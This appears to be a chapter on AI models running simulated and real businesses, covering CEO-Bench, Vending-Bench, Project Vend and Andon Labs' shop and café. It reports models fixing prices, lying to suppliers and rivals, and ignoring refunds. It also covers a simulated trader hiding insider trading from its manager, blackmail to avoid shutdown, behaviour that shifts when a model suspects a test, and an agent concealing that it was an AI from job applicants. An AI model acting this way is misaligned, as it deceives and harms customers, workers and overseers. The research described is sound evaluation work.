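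Branches are also easier to compare than head offices, but a branch manager doesn't negotiate mergers or decide which businesses the company should be in. An investment firm that owns dozens of small companies could come closer to testing an AI chief executive. It could give AI advisers to randomly chosen companies, and later let the AI make small decisions alone before trusting it with large ones.

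## AI models running simulated companies

In a simulation, an AI model can run a whole company for a few hundred dollars in computing fees, and nobody suffers if the company goes bankrupt. A trial across 120 real branches would take at least two years, and the owners would bear any losses. Simulations also let researchers see how a model treats suppliers, customers and rivals when no manager is watching. So far, the best models have made millions in some runs and gone bankrupt in others, and several have lied or fixed prices.

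### How CEO-Bench works

In *CEO-Bench*, Princeton University researchers Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) put AI models in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company sells subscriptions and starts with $1 million and no customers. The score is the cash left at the end, and a run stops early if cash falls below zero.

The model makes its decisions once a simulated week. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, improving the product, adding computing capacity and negotiating with large corporate customers. It can also write its own programs to search the company's records. At the start of each week, the software clears everything from the model's working memory except its instructions and a file of notes the model has written for itself.

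The market consists of 26 customer groups. Every customer has a budget and requires a certain quality, which rises with the price. Let Q be the quality that a customer perceives in a subscription plan, and R(p) the lowest quality that the customer will accept at price p. An ordinary customer buys a plan within budget only if

Q ≥ R(p).

If several plans pass this test, the customer chooses the one with the largest gap between Q and R(p). Perceived quality depends on the product and on outages, slow support, usage limits and in-product advertisements. The model has no access to Q or R(p), so it has to infer them from cancellations, complaints and sales.

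Suppose a customer requires a quality of 55 at $25 a month and perceives a quality of 62. If a competitor's launch raises the requirement to 65, and no other plan is good enough, the customer will cancel on the next billing date, even though the company has changed nothing. Competitors also copy part of any general improvement to the product, but improvements for one customer group are harder to copy.

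Many decisions have delayed effects. If the model fills the product with advertisements, it earns money the same day. Customers like the product less at once, but they cancel only when their next monthly bill is due. Their cancellations then damage the company's reputation, which later reduces the number of new customers. Investment in quality costs money first and brings in revenue weeks later. Formulas determine what customers do, because the designers did not want a second AI to reward a model for empty promises, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup*.

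### A simple strategy beat every model

The designers published their first results in June 2026 and revised them in July. In the July results, 16 models each ran the company three times, and it went bankrupt in 25 of the 48 runs.

| Who ran the company | Most cash at the end of a run | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy without AI | $15.8 million | 0 of 1 | 500 |
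| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 | 414 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 | 36 |

The fixed strategy is simple. It offers plans at $12, $25 and $55 and focuses on one customer group. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to it. It adjusts computing capacity weekly to match recent use. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops all optional spending. It does no market research and ignores corporate customers.

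The stronger models did some things that a good executive would do. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated which customers were likely to cancel and how much cash the company would lose as a result. Claude Fable 5 put 88 percent of its development budget into improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 11 percent for Grok 4.20. In its best run, Fable 5 also lost money at first, with cash falling to about $626,000 by day 30 before the investment paid off.

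Caution kept some companies from going bankrupt but did not make them profitable. Three models avoided bankruptcy in every run, but none ever finished with $400,000 or more. Claude Opus 4.7 mostly responded to setbacks by cutting costs and waiting, and it lost more than 90% of its starting cash even in its best run.

### How far to trust the scores

The table shows each model's best run, but a company that appointed GPT-5.6 Sol would get only one attempt. Sol's other two companies failed after about 190 days. If bankrupt runs count as zero, Sol averaged $3.8 million and Fable 5 averaged at most $8.4 million. One of Fable 5's runs went bankrupt, and neither of the others ended above $12.6 million. Reporting the best of three runs overstates the performance of erratic models most, because a model that succeeds one time in three has a 70 percent chance of at least one success in three attempts.

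The designers tried 24 versions of the fixed strategy in the same simulation and reported the best. Its advertising channel was also set using the simulator's own tables, which showed the most effective one for its customers, while the models had to work out the best channel from sales records. The founder of a real company has no such tables and cannot try 24 strategies first. The comparison shows that a simple, profitable plan existed and that models with far more tools did not find one as good, but it doesn't show that fixed rules would beat AI in an unfamiliar market.

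Every run also used the same random seed, the starting number from which the simulation generates its chance events. With another seed, a different model might have done best, or a strategy that depends on one customer group might have done worse.

The June results were very different. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 reached $47.15 million, Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million. All three beat the fixed strategy, which had the same score as in July. GPT-5.5's result fell to $33,000 within a month, so someone who read only one version could easily have drawn too strong a conclusion. Results also depend heavily on the software around a model. Fable 5 and Sol took fewer actions and earned less when the designers ran them through programming tools made by the models' own developers.

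Fable 5's June score is even harder to interpret because the model refused some requests. According to Chen and colleagues, one of its runs stopped because it refused to continue, and in the other two, Opus 4.8 sometimes took over when Fable 5 refused a request. The $47.15 million was therefore partly Opus 4.8's work.

The designers published no human scores. Professionals beat the models in Han and colleagues' finance simulation, but nobody knows whether an experienced executive would beat them here. The designers estimate that the company could end with about $2.2 billion, far more than any result in the table. But they assume the company starts $9.2 million of research projects on the first day, when it has $1 million in the bank. Even a skilled manager could not follow that plan, but might easily beat the fixed strategy.

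Final cash is also an odd measure of a company's success. Sol had lost its last customer by day 420 of its best run, and Opus 4.8 had none left by the middle of its best run. As in the earlier example of sales and reputation, the score leaves out something most owners would value, in this case a business that still has customers. The models were not necessarily wrong to run the company down, because the instructions rewarded only cash.

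The simulation entirely leaves out other parts of a chief executive's job, such as fundraising, security and legal compliance, and it reduces the product to a quality score. Doing well in it would show that a model is good at setting prices and budgets under uncertainty, which is valuable, but not that it can invent a product or persuade an engineer to stay.

### A year with a vending machine

Vending-Bench 2 is a smaller simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests how safely AI models behave. A model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them, set prices, pay daily fees, and deal with failed deliveries and refund demands. Its score is its average final balance over five runs, which is a fairer measure than the best of three.

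In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, Futurism reported. By July the record was $11,182, set by Claude Opus 5 in a run against competing models, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. A strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, which tracks the scores. That figure is calculated from earnings of $206 a day for 302 days, not from a person's run. It also assumes a vending machine with no rivals nearby, so Opus 5's score may not be comparable.

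Some models rank in opposite order in the two simulations. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 with the vending machine, however much reasoning it was allowed. In CEO-Bench, Fable 5 made millions while Opus 4.7 lost nearly everything. Once a model has found good suppliers, it can make money from a vending machine by restocking steadily, whereas the software company has to spend heavily for weeks before it earns much. An owner who relies on a single test of business skill could therefore choose the wrong model.

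### Fixing prices

In the Arena version of Vending-Bench, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed in it in July 2026, on a simulated San Francisco street. They wrote under pseudonyms and soon began to coordinate their prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). According to a TechCrunch report quoted by the software developer Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

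Invented sales figures show why both moves were tempting. Suppose 300 people a day each buy a drink from the cheapest machine, splitting equally between machines that tie for the lowest price.

| Prices | Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $65 | $65 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $192 | $0 |
| All three charge $1.55 after a price war | $5 | $5 |

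A day of cheating earns Sol an extra $127. But if its rivals then start a price war, Sol loses $60 a day compared with the agreement, and by the third day of the price war it is worse off than if it had not cheated. Breaking the agreement can still be good for the public, because customers are better off when the cartel collapses. Proposing to fix the price is a more serious offence than breaking the agreement, because such agreements between rivals are illegal in most countries.

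Some models are more inclined to collude than others. Andon Labs reports that in five Arena runs in June, Fable 5 was the only model that started a price agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, while GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination. GPT-5.5 had joined price cartels in an earlier test, so it does not always refuse.

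Models can keep prices high without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over repeated rounds in a simulated market. Each copy could see past prices and its own sales and profits, and could write plans for later rounds, but it could not contact its rival. Prices settled above the competitive level, which is the level at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone.

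The wording of the instructions affected the prices the models set. The economists compared two versions, both of which told the model to maximise long-run profit. One added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume, and the other warned against actions that would undermine profit. Prices were lower with the first version. The models' written plans suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid a price war.

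This is harder for the authorities to deal with than Sol's emails. American law generally forbids rivals to agree on a price, but a firm may watch a competitor's price and decide not to undercut it. A manager who told an AI to protect the firm's long-run profit might unintentionally raise prices across a market, with no agreement for an investigator to find. The study used a simple market and a model that is now old, so it does not show how often this would happen among many firms with changing products.

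### Lying to suppliers, rivals and managers

Opus 5 made the most money in the July Arena runs and broke the most agreements. It broke 11, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, which cites TechCrunch. Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also invented better offers from other suppliers when it haggled, and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Without being told to, it began wholesaling and offered rivals bulk discounts if they accepted its retail prices.

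False claims about rival offers are common in human bargaining too, and many buyers would call them tactics. Ignoring customers who are owed money is harder to excuse. Vending-Bench's instruction to do whatever it takes to maximise their money accounts for some of the models' behaviour. Owners do say such things to managers, but few mean them literally, and a good manager would understand that paying refunds is still part of the job.

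The best-known example of deception in a simulated firm comes from an older paper, *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They made GPT-4 a stock trader at an invented company. A manager wrote to GPT-4 that the company was doing badly and needed better results, and GPT-4's search for ordinary trades went poorly. A colleague then told it about a merger that was not yet public. GPT-4 had been told that the company did not allow trading on such information.

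The model traded on the merger tip in roughly three-quarters of the runs. When it reported the trade to its manager, it usually hid the tip and credited market trends or its own analysis. If the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger in advance, it usually said no. Nobody had told it to trade illegally or to lie. It traded on the tip less often when the researchers reduced the pressure or stated clearly that insider trading was forbidden, but even the strongest warnings did not stop it completely.

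Researchers at the Bank of Italy tested about a dozen later models on a similar temptation in 2024. Each model played the head of a financial company that could repay its debts by misusing its customers' money. Some models were far more willing to do this than others, and expected profit and the strictness of regulation influenced their choices much as economic theory predicts for people. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that, although a model cannot be imprisoned, ordinary deterrents can still affect its decisions.

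Apollo Research returned to the insider-trading scenario in 2025 with a newer model, Llama 3.3, and looked for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. A fairly simple detector could usually distinguish its honest answers from its deceptive ones, though the researchers did not consider the method a robust defence. If the method improves, it could become an advantage of AI managers, because a board cannot examine a human executive in this way.

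Dishonesty has not consistently made models more successful, so an owner who wants a capable model may not have to accept a dishonest one. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. However, GPT-5.5 quoted genuine prices to suppliers, refunded every customer and still beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Opus 4.7 paid none of the hundreds of refunds its customers requested. Fable 5 tried hardest to fix prices in June but earned less than both its rivals.

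Vending-Bench probably makes lying look more profitable than it is. According to The Decoder, CEO-Bench's designers criticize it for using an AI to play the suppliers, because that AI may give a model better terms in return for unrealistic promises. A real wholesaler could ask to see the rival offer a buyer claims to have, and real customers can complain to a regulator or warn others. But some lies would work better in real life, where a buyer can spend years building trust before abusing it.

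### Do the models know that it is a simulation?

The companies in these tests are imaginary, and the models sometimes detect this. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If a model has identified a test as a simulation in which nobody will get hurt, its lies may be no more alarming than a bluff in poker, and may not predict how it would behave when running a real company.

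Fable 5's other reasoning makes this less reassuring. Early in one run, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later, it considered proposing a price agreement to a rival as "market stabilization", with "plausible deniability". It would not have needed an excuse if it had assumed that nothing in the game mattered.

Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to make it. If it had treated everything in the simulation as harmless, it should have been willing to commit fraud too. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an offence rather than on how much harm it would do. A simpler explanation is that fraud is easier to recognise as wrong than sharp bargaining, so training may have covered it more thoroughly.

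Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 handled email at an invented company and learned that an executive planned to shut it down. It also had evidence of the executive's affair, which it could use for blackmail. The model attempted blackmail in about 55 percent of cases where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of cases where it wrote that it thought it was in a test. The video-game comparison predicts the opposite, though what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its choice.

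TechFeed reports a different reply from Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, who says nobody has shown that models can tell a test from real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from life. An AI manager would find this especially hard because it would know a real company mainly through emails, databases and payment records, which look much the same in a good simulation. If it mistook a real customer for an invented one, the customer would still lose money.

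Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5, meaning no new signs that the model pursues unintended goals. According to TechFeed, Anthropic also reported a lower rate of deception than in its other recent models. Anthropic's and Andon Labs' findings could both be right, because Anthropic averaged the model's behaviour over many situations, while Andon Labs put it in a contest with a single goal. The contest is closer to the position of an AI that must meet a profit target. Agents also exceeded their authority in other tests in 2026.

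A company could test how an AI would treat its customers by giving it the same decisions twice, once labelled as a simulation and once made to look real. If the model behaved worse in the labelled version, the company could worry less about the Arena results. If it behaved worse in the realistic version, good conduct in tests before its appointment would be weak evidence of how it would behave at work. Shops run by AI, such as Project Vend and Andon Market, avoid this problem because their customers and money are real.

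## AI models running real shops and cafés

Andon Labs, which created the Vending-Bench simulation, has also put AI agents in charge of real vending machines, a shop and a café. The customers spend their own money, and the shop and the café employ people. The vending machines eventually made a profit in most weeks. When the press last reported their figures, the shop and the café had spent far more than they had earned.

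### A fridge in Anthropic's office

The first trial, Project Vend, ran for about a month in Anthropic's San Francisco office in the spring of 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator, a few baskets and a tablet for payments. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers online and chatted with customers on the office messaging service. Employees of Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and its email tool could not reach the outside world, so the trial was still partly a simulation, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*.

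Claudius found unusual products quickly and refused orders for sensitive items, but it lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which had become an office craze, for less than it had paid for them. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account it had invented.

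It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic's employees, who made up about 99 percent of the customers, got 25 percent off. If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, that discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius praised the point and said it would get rid of discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, whereas a new human shopkeeper who made the same mistake would probably remember the conversation.

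On 31 March, Claudius made up a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees reminded it that it was a language model, it sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered by making up a meeting in which the team explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

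Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but that better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures. It also thought AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". Anthropic has an interest in that prediction because it sells the model, but it tested it by continuing the trial.

### Newer models and an AI boss

In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and suppliers, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering, but it still could not buy anything without a human. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) shows that the business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and that weeks with a loss became rare. Andon Labs had meanwhile installed similar machines at other companies.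 Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines with total sales of more than $14,000, or about $2,000 each, but does not treat these sales as profit.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. It set sales targets, required Claudius to report to it, and had to approve financial decisions. In one message, it listed a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

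One of Cash's tasks was to stop Claudius from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. Cash also refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer. But it approved about eight times as many as it refused, so a request had roughly an 89 percent chance of success. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. An invented week shows how this could leave the shop worse off:

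| Type of leniency | Cost each | Number before Cash | Number under Cash | Cost before | Cost under Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $2 | 50 | 10 | $100 | $20 |
| Free items | $10 | 10 | 5 | $100 | $50 |
| Refunds | $15 | 5 | 15 | $75 | $225 |
| Store credits | $15 | 5 | 10 | $75 | $150 |
| Total | | | | $350 | $445 |

Cash, the shop's chief executive, did well at cutting discounts, but refunds rose. Some of the extra refunds may have gone to customers who deserved them, and a growing business will have more refunds. Still, Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Cash. Cash and Claudius also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

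Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius had many of the same blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. Suppose Claudius approves 30 percent of bad requests. If its boss made mistakes just as often but independently, 9 percent would get past both of them, but if its boss always made the same mistakes, the share would stay at 30 percent. A company therefore has a reason to choose a different model, or a person, to supervise an AI.

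Anthropic thought one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to follow a procedure for each new product, using its research tools to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The tools also helped a lot. Prices and wait times increased, but both became realistic. A third agent that designed T-shirts and other merchandise also did well, perhaps because its job did not overlap with Claudius's.

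This is Anthropic's judgement rather than a measurement, because the company changed the models, tools and instructions at overlapping times. Customers' behaviour also changed, as many employees grew tired of begging for discounts. Anthropic could have learned more about Cash by switching it on and off in alternate weeks or using it in only one city.

Even with these improvements, the agents were easily led into mistakes. An employee proposed that the shop fix a price for onions to be bought in January. Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the price had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed the employee $60. Another employee then told the agents that American law has banned onion futures since 1958, and Cash cancelled the deal. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who made the report as a security guard at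 $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee named Mihir had become the company's chief executive, after a colleague claimed without evidence that his whole department had voted for a name Mihir had suggested.

Anthropic's staff teased the shop but wanted it to succeed. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tried Claudius in their newsroom, had no such loyalty. They persuaded it to give away snacks and even a PlayStation 5, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. Anyone who runs a real business will also meet customers who try to talk their way into free goods.

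### Andon Market

In 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna a much larger business to run. The lab leased a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district for three years at $7,500 a month. It then gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Andon Market opened in April and sells books, candles, prints and games. A separate monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab if Luna breaks a rule, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

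Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It advertised the jobs online and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It rejected physics and computer science students because they had no shop experience. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes Luna's explanation that mentioning this in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants". Hiding the most unusual fact about a job may help an employer recruit, but it is unfair to the applicants.

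SUCCESS reports that Luna paid the women it hired $2 an hour less than the one man. With so few employees, the gap could reflect differences in experience, but any employer would have to be able to explain it. Luna also saw on a security camera that an employee was looking at a phone during a quiet hour, and updated the staff handbook in response.

Several of its mistakes were funny. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because of a drop-down menu of places that began with A. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and had to email everyone to ask who could come in.

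Two psychiatry researchers from Boston, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy two mugs in June. Luna was offline and had not given the employee in the shop authority to take payment, so the researchers exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions. The mugs arrived broken.

Soon after the store opened, Luna predicted that it would make a profit within three months, which the owners thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. But after five months, the store's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186, according to a Time magazine report summarised in The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*.

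That figure is hard to interpret because it is unclear which costs Luna paid from its balance. The balance fell by $38,814, and five months' rent comes to $37,500. If Luna paid the rent from it, the shop's income nearly covered all its other costs, including stock, the mural and wages. That would be a respectable start for a new boutique. But Andon Labs is the legal employer of the staff, and if it paid them from other funds, the shop lost much more than $38,814. Two full-time employees on $20 an hour, for example, would cost about $35,000 over five months. The balance also leaves out the value of unsold stock.

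An AI manager draws no salary but needs paid human help. Suppose a human manager would cost $6,000 a month, and Luna needs 60 hours of help a month from people who cost $50 an hour. The owner would save $3,000 a month, so the business could earn up to $3,000 a month less under Luna than under a human manager without leaving the owner worse off. If Luna needed 120 hours of help, the saving would disappear.

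### How Luna dismissed an employee

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The lab believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. In its blog post, *AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire*, the lab admitted that "we had to remind her to act", as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports.

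Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human* quotes logs from the period before the decision. After the lab asked whether the shop had basic rules for its staff, Luna wrote a handbook. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. When the employee began arriving late almost every day, Luna excused each incident. It once replied that a 10:45 arrival was "no problem at all", and the employee clocked in at 11:08. One Sunday, when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late.

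Eventually, the lab asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning, milder than the written warning its own rules allowed after the third late arrival. It said it did not think dismissal was justified yet, because it had no earlier warning on file. A lab staff member replied that people had already discussed the lateness with the employee several times, and asked Luna to consider "if this is really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this reply. Humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

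Lukas Petersson, who co-founded and runs Andon Labs, admitted to Time that this was "a leading question". Luna had no way to check the lab's account of the earlier conversations, and the question made clear which answer the lab wanted. Although the AI formally made the decision and humans approved it, a human seems to have made it in practice and obtained the AI's agreement. Employers could use this arrangement to blame a machine for dismissals they wanted anyway, which is one reason the laws on automated dismissal matter.

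The accounts differ on whether Luna had warned the employee. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued warnings and arranged training for months. The logs in Mint contain only friendly replies until the lab intervened. Luna also said it had no warning on file, which fits the logs better than The Next Web's report.

Andon Labs also replayed the case with seven leading AI models, News Anyway reports. The lab said on X that Luna was using Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, "but most models would have done the same", according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. This makes it less likely that the recommendation was a quirk of one model. But Luna's main failure was to overlook the problem for months, and a replay that begins with the evidence already collected cannot test whether another model would have noticed the problem. If the replay also included the leading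 question, most of the models might have agreed only because the question suggested the answer.

Petersson thinks a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner, and another shop employee agreed. He took this as evidence that AI bosses are not more ruthless than human ones. Yet the employee may have been worse off under a lenient boss. A manager who followed the handbook would have issued a warning after the third late arrival, and the employee could have improved or found another job. Luna instead spent months replying that everything was fine, then recommended dismissal for the same late arrivals it had excused.

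### Generous to whoever is asking

The lateness was part of a pattern. According to TechFeed, Luna and Mona, an AI agent that manages Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, approved all 26 time-off requests they received and gave no warnings for 27 late arrivals. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) adds that seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the business closed.

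Luna also let an employee work every day in May to save for a car. California restricts seven-day weeks and can require higher pay for them, so this exposed Andon Labs to legal trouble. Luna later wrote that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one". That describes the fault well, but a model that can describe a fault after someone points it out may still repeat it. In July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5, it recorded "no issue" after an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late.

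Fable 5 formed price cartels in most of its runs in one set of simulations, yet it gave in easily to a real employee. One explanation is that Anthropic trained its models to be helpful, and the person asking for help is usually the one writing the message. The late employee wrote to Luna, but the customers who found the door locked did not. However, customers in Vending-Bench also wrote to ask for refunds, and some models ignored them. The instructions probably account for more of the difference. The models in Vending-Bench had instructions to do whatever it takes to make money, while Luna also had staff to look after and a lab watching it.

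Models differ in how they balance the interests of a business and its staff. LobsterBlog describes tests by Andon Labs in which GLM 5.2 favoured the employee in 63 percent of conflicts with the business, while GPT-5.6 Sol favoured the business in 74 percent. An owner who chooses between these models is also choosing, perhaps without realising it, how to divide money and free time between the business and its staff. Petersson expects developers to train future models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, and he told Time that people may not want to live in a world where such models can fire them.

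Luna could already be strict about problems it could spot without remembering earlier shifts. When an employee who was working alone wrote that they were popping out, Luna ordered them to come straight back, checked the door camera and recorded a "significant performance issue". Luna would need to remember earlier shifts to notice that an employee was often late, so better memory might make it stricter without any change in its attitude to staff.

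### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini, handles everything except making and serving the food and drink. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, Fortune (2026) reports.

Mona was worse at buying food. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. After fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. One barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, told the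 news agency AFP that ordering "isn't really her strong suit", according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop*.

Mona had a good deal of general information about cooking but lacked information about what was in this kitchen. Each barista knew from the first day that there was no stove, but Mona could not have found this in any price or sales record. This is a very small example of Hayek's knowledge problem. Mona could have solved it by asking the staff before each large order, much as Claudius improved once it had to check costs before quoting a price.

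The café had made more than $5,700 in sales when Daily Sabah reported on it, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000. If the sales money went back into the same account, Mona had spent at least $21,000 or so. Much of this went on one-time set-up costs, so the figures don't show whether the café loses money on an ordinary day. According to Distill Intelligence, Mona also ran one event at a loss to try to attract publicity.

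### What a real shop can and cannot show

A simulation's designers decide in advance what can happen, and they would not have thought to include the onion contract, the vote for Mihir or the exploding eggs. The software also carries out every order the model gives, whereas real shops have customers who cheat for fun, deliveries that break and employees who need an answer at once. Real shops also show whether a model acts without being prompted. CEO-Bench prompts the model every simulated week, but Luna didn't look at the attendance record because nobody prompted it to.

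The trials provide much less evidence about whether an AI runs a shop better than a person would, because Andon Labs did not open a similar shop with a human manager, the same budget and the same rent. Many new boutiques lose money in their first five months, and a human with $100,000 might have had less left than Luna. A human manager would almost certainly have needed a salary, but most would not need their employer to remind them of their own rules.

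Publicity also makes the sales figures less useful. Andon Market advertises on its home page that it has appeared on the front page of The New York Times, coverage that a human-run gift shop could not have bought with its whole budget. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post under its own name, Luna conceded that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI, but argued that only a good shop would bring them back. Axios was unimpressed by the merchandise in *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except to promote Andon Labs. Publicity can also harm the shop by attracting people who want to trick the AI, as Claudius's customers did, and nobody knows whether this harm outweighs the benefit of the extra attention.

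Andon Labs also protects its staff from Luna's mistakes by guaranteeing their pay, and it says that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. This is the right way to treat people in an experiment, but they may tolerate a lost rota more readily than employees who might miss their rent. The lab can also afford to keep a shop open at a loss because it learns from the failures. An ordinary owner would intervene sooner or close the shop.

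Luna's record also combines the results of several models. At the opening it ran on models from Anthropic and Google, according to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), and Andon Labs has since moved it to newer ones. This is realistic, since companies will upgrade their software too. But if the shop makes a profit next year, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was the new models, the tools, the staff or the neighbourhood.

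A company called Skyfall has planned a trial in which it would buy an existing business and install an AI chief executive. Unlike Andon Market, this business would have accounts from before the AI took over, so Skyfall could compare the AI's results with those of its human predecessor. The comparison would be misleading if Skyfall bought the business after an unusually bad year, because profits would probably recover under almost any manager and the AI would get the credit.

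## AI appointed to boards and offices, and what the law allows

Andon Labs let its agents run shops without giving them any office that the law recognises. Since 2014, several other companies, a national wealth fund and a government have announced that an AI system holds a post such as director, chief executive or minister, but most of these systems seem to control less than Luna does in its gift shop.

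### Six appointments

| System and organisation | Announced as | What it does | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL, Deep Knowledge Ventures, Hong Kong (2014) | Board member with a vote | Analyses possible investments in biotechnology | The human partners |
| Tang Yu, NetDragon Websoft, China (2022) | Rotating chief executive of a subsidiary | Supplies data for decisions and speeds up routine processes | The company's human managers and directors |
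| Mika, Dictador, a rum brand (2022) | Chief executive | Helps to find customers and choose artists for bottle designs | Human executives |
| Aiden Insight, International Holding Company, Abu Dhabi (2024) | Board observer | Comments on live board discussions | The directors, since it has no vote |
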